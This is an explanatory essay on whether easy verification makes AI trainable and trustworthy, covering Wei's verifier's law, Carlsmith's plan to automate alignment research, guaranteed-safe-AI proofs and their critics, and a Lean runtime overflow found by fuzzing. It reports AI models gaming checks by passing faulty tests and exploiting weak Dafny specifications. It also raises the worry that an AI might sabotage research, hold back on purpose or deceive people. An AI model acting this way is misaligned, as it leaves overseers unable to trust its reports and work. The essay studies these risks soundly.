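In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, so AI should acquire the most easily verified abilities soonest. He considers a task ideal for training if everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and scores can rank one answer above another. He contrasts such tasks with proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to suggest but years to test.

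The results since 2022 broadly fit Wei's rule. AI has advanced greatly in mathematics, where Lean can check each attempt. In the competition to design proteins for immune cells, no team could reliably rank its own designs. People can also make a task easier to check beforehand, for example by writing an answer key or good tests. But the rule applies to whatever the check rewards. Passing a faulty test is also easy to verify, and DeepSeek's small prover became good at it.

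If Wei is right, AI could become very capable before anyone can rely on it for alignment research, much of which is hard to check. Joe Carlsmith addressed this in 2025 in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He divides research into three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
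| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Working out what happens inside a neural network |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Explaining why a whole safety strategy should work |

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first. People have a good record of judging normal science, and companies have strong reasons to improve AI's work in fields like biology, which pose similar difficulties. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual work. They might test whether debates between AI systems help people reach the right answer, or look for signs inside a model that it is trying to mislead its users.

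He sets a modest target, an AI that does alignment research safely and about as well as the best human experts but need not be a superintelligence. He still has serious doubts. The AI might sabotage its research or deliberately hold back. Judging conceptual work might require conceptual advances that people can't make without AI's help. Splitting a hard question into easy ones might not work either, since a crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory however it was divided. There also might not be enough time.

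Part of this plan gives up the main advantage of cheap checks. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. People who accept an AI's argument because they have studied how the AI behaves elsewhere are trusting the AI, whereas Cole's audience didn't have to trust Cole.

Normal science can also be slow to correct itself. *Nature* took more than two years to correct the A-Lab paper. The dispute reached a fairly clear result, as Carlsmith would expect, but an AI company in a race might not wait that long.

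### Guaranteed safe AI

Another group wants to replace judgment with proof wherever possible. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro observed that people can check an AI's proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that wrote them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a general design with three parts.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical tank. A *world model* describes mathematically how the temperature could change after each setting the AI might choose. A *safety specification* defines what is acceptable, such as a chance below one in a million that the tank exceeds 50 degrees in the next hour. A *verifier* then checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI's choices meet the specification, and it can do this even if nobody understands how the AI works.

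This extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from the computer to the world outside it, so the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model in a simple case. If the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps will be safe in reality with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. But the one in 10,000 figure has to come from evidence about the world, not a proof.

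Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no such model will be good enough for the threats that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Showing that a piece of DNA is harmless would be much harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

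Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe according to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time thinking directly about what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proponents' reply, argues that a model can be correct without being detailed. The model of the tank doesn't have to predict the exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Nobody can predict how people will behave, so the model can allow for everything they might do, and the proof must then cover every case. A separate monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a simple backup controller if they disagree. The proofs can also establish a narrower property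 than "harmless". One reader of Dickson's post noted that the original proposal was for DNA machines that can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

This answer works well for tanks and DNA machines, but less well when an AI deals with people in many different ways. If the model includes everything a person might do with a chatbot's reply, hardly any useful reply can be proved safe. Blocking a list of known pathogens also won't stop somebody from making a new one.

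Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if it could predict the world well. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's own model might also be in a form that nobody can audit.

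Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour. One result is that even simplified versions of a system verifying its own meaning are *NP-complete*. This puts them among the hardest problems in NP, but their "yes" answers still have certificates that can be checked quickly. The difficulty of defining "harm" is more serious, because no certificate can show that a system avoids harm until someone has defined it.

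The largest attempt to build such systems, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved towards software. ARIA, a British government research agency, started the programme under Dalrymple. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim, in early 2024, was to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA stopped investing in specialised AI for this purpose, explaining that general AI had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* later announced that the programme's applications would shift from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA didn't concede that the critics were right, but the programme now concentrates on the area where they also think proofs work best.

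### A fault beneath a proved program

Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison and Claude made lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression program zlib. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Claude. The main theorem is that, for any data up to a size limit, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, which no number of tests could establish.

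The theorem does not guarantee that compression saves space. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip's other proofs, which cover parts of the standard compression method, help to rule this out. The main theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas a decompressor in everyday use will also receive damaged and malicious files.

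Kiran Gopinathan tested the program with such files and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, then asked it to look for faults. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program 105 million times on deliberately altered inputs, a method called *fuzzing*. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

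The more serious one was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for basic jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Sizes in the computer run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from 0. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data, which made the sum

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

and the computer treated this as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Overwriting memory in this way can let an attacker take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean until Lean fixed it on 14 April.

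The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which no theorems covered. When a file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the code tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

Neither fault made the theorem false, but anyone who runs a verified program relies on the runtime as well as the compiler.

Gopinathan still finds it more remarkable that the verified code had no errors, and compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. That study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps. But lean-zip avoids memory errors in large part because of how Lean is designed. Claude, which hadn't seen the theorems, attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system.

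### Programs that meet a bad specification

lean-zip was an unusually good candidate because its main requirement fits in one line. Most programs have nothing so simple. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works. That is true of the features they can see, but they can't tell whether the site is leaking their password, which is the kind of flaw Wentworth worries about.

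In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained openly available models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. The models' verified score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but some of the improvement came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

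Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's errors. On the remaining tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks differ, but they are better evidence that the models had learned to write correct programs. In Lean, Tan kept the model fixed and gave it a system for splitting proofs into parts and repairing them. The model's success rate on a small pilot set rose from 46.2 to 69.2 percent. Early results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak.

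These results are for particular models, and lean-zip shows that a stronger model could already do more with an expert's guidance. Writing proofs has traditionally been a large part of the work, and Tan cites ratios of three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. As AI reduces that work, writing the specification may become the largest task. Even in mathematics, where the concepts are exact, Tan notes that a team of experts once needed a month just to state one difficult theorem in Lean.

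### What the two sides really disagree about

Both sides accept that checking is easier than finding in some cases and not in others, so much of the argument over this is irrelevant. Their predictions differ mainly for three other reasons.

**They disagree about whether one missed flaw is fatal.** Wentworth argues that if survival depends on even one property that people can't check, such as whether an AI is deceiving them, they can't safely hand the work over. His critics reply that people can check for many kinds of deception, and that finding the simple kinds would warn them to stop or change how they train AI. The software evidence supports both arguments. The faults Claude found were in parts of the software that the proofs didn't cover, and an attacker would have needed only one of them. But Gopinathan found them first, and Lean's developers soon fixed the runtime. So Christiano's approach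 looks good when people can fail and try again, and Wentworth's warning matters most when they can't.

The dispute is about whether people can specify what matters. Researchers have written precise specifications for compression and the Riemann hypothesis, and may do so for some machines. But nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that would work for a general-purpose chatbot. Proving things faster doesn't solve this, because an AI can prove only what somebody has stated. AI can also draft specifications, but somebody has to check them.

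It is still unclear whether success on checkable problems will help with problems people can't check. Yudkowsky doubts that any output people can check would be powerful enough, while Carlsmith hopes that people will learn from checkable research how to judge the rest. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this, since people had stated problems like the Riemann hypothesis long before AI solved them. A better test would be to give AI-assisted judges difficult arguments from fields where the right answer is known but hidden from them, and see whether they do better than experts working alone. Even a good result would leave some doubt about philosophy or safety strategy, where there are no known answers to check against.
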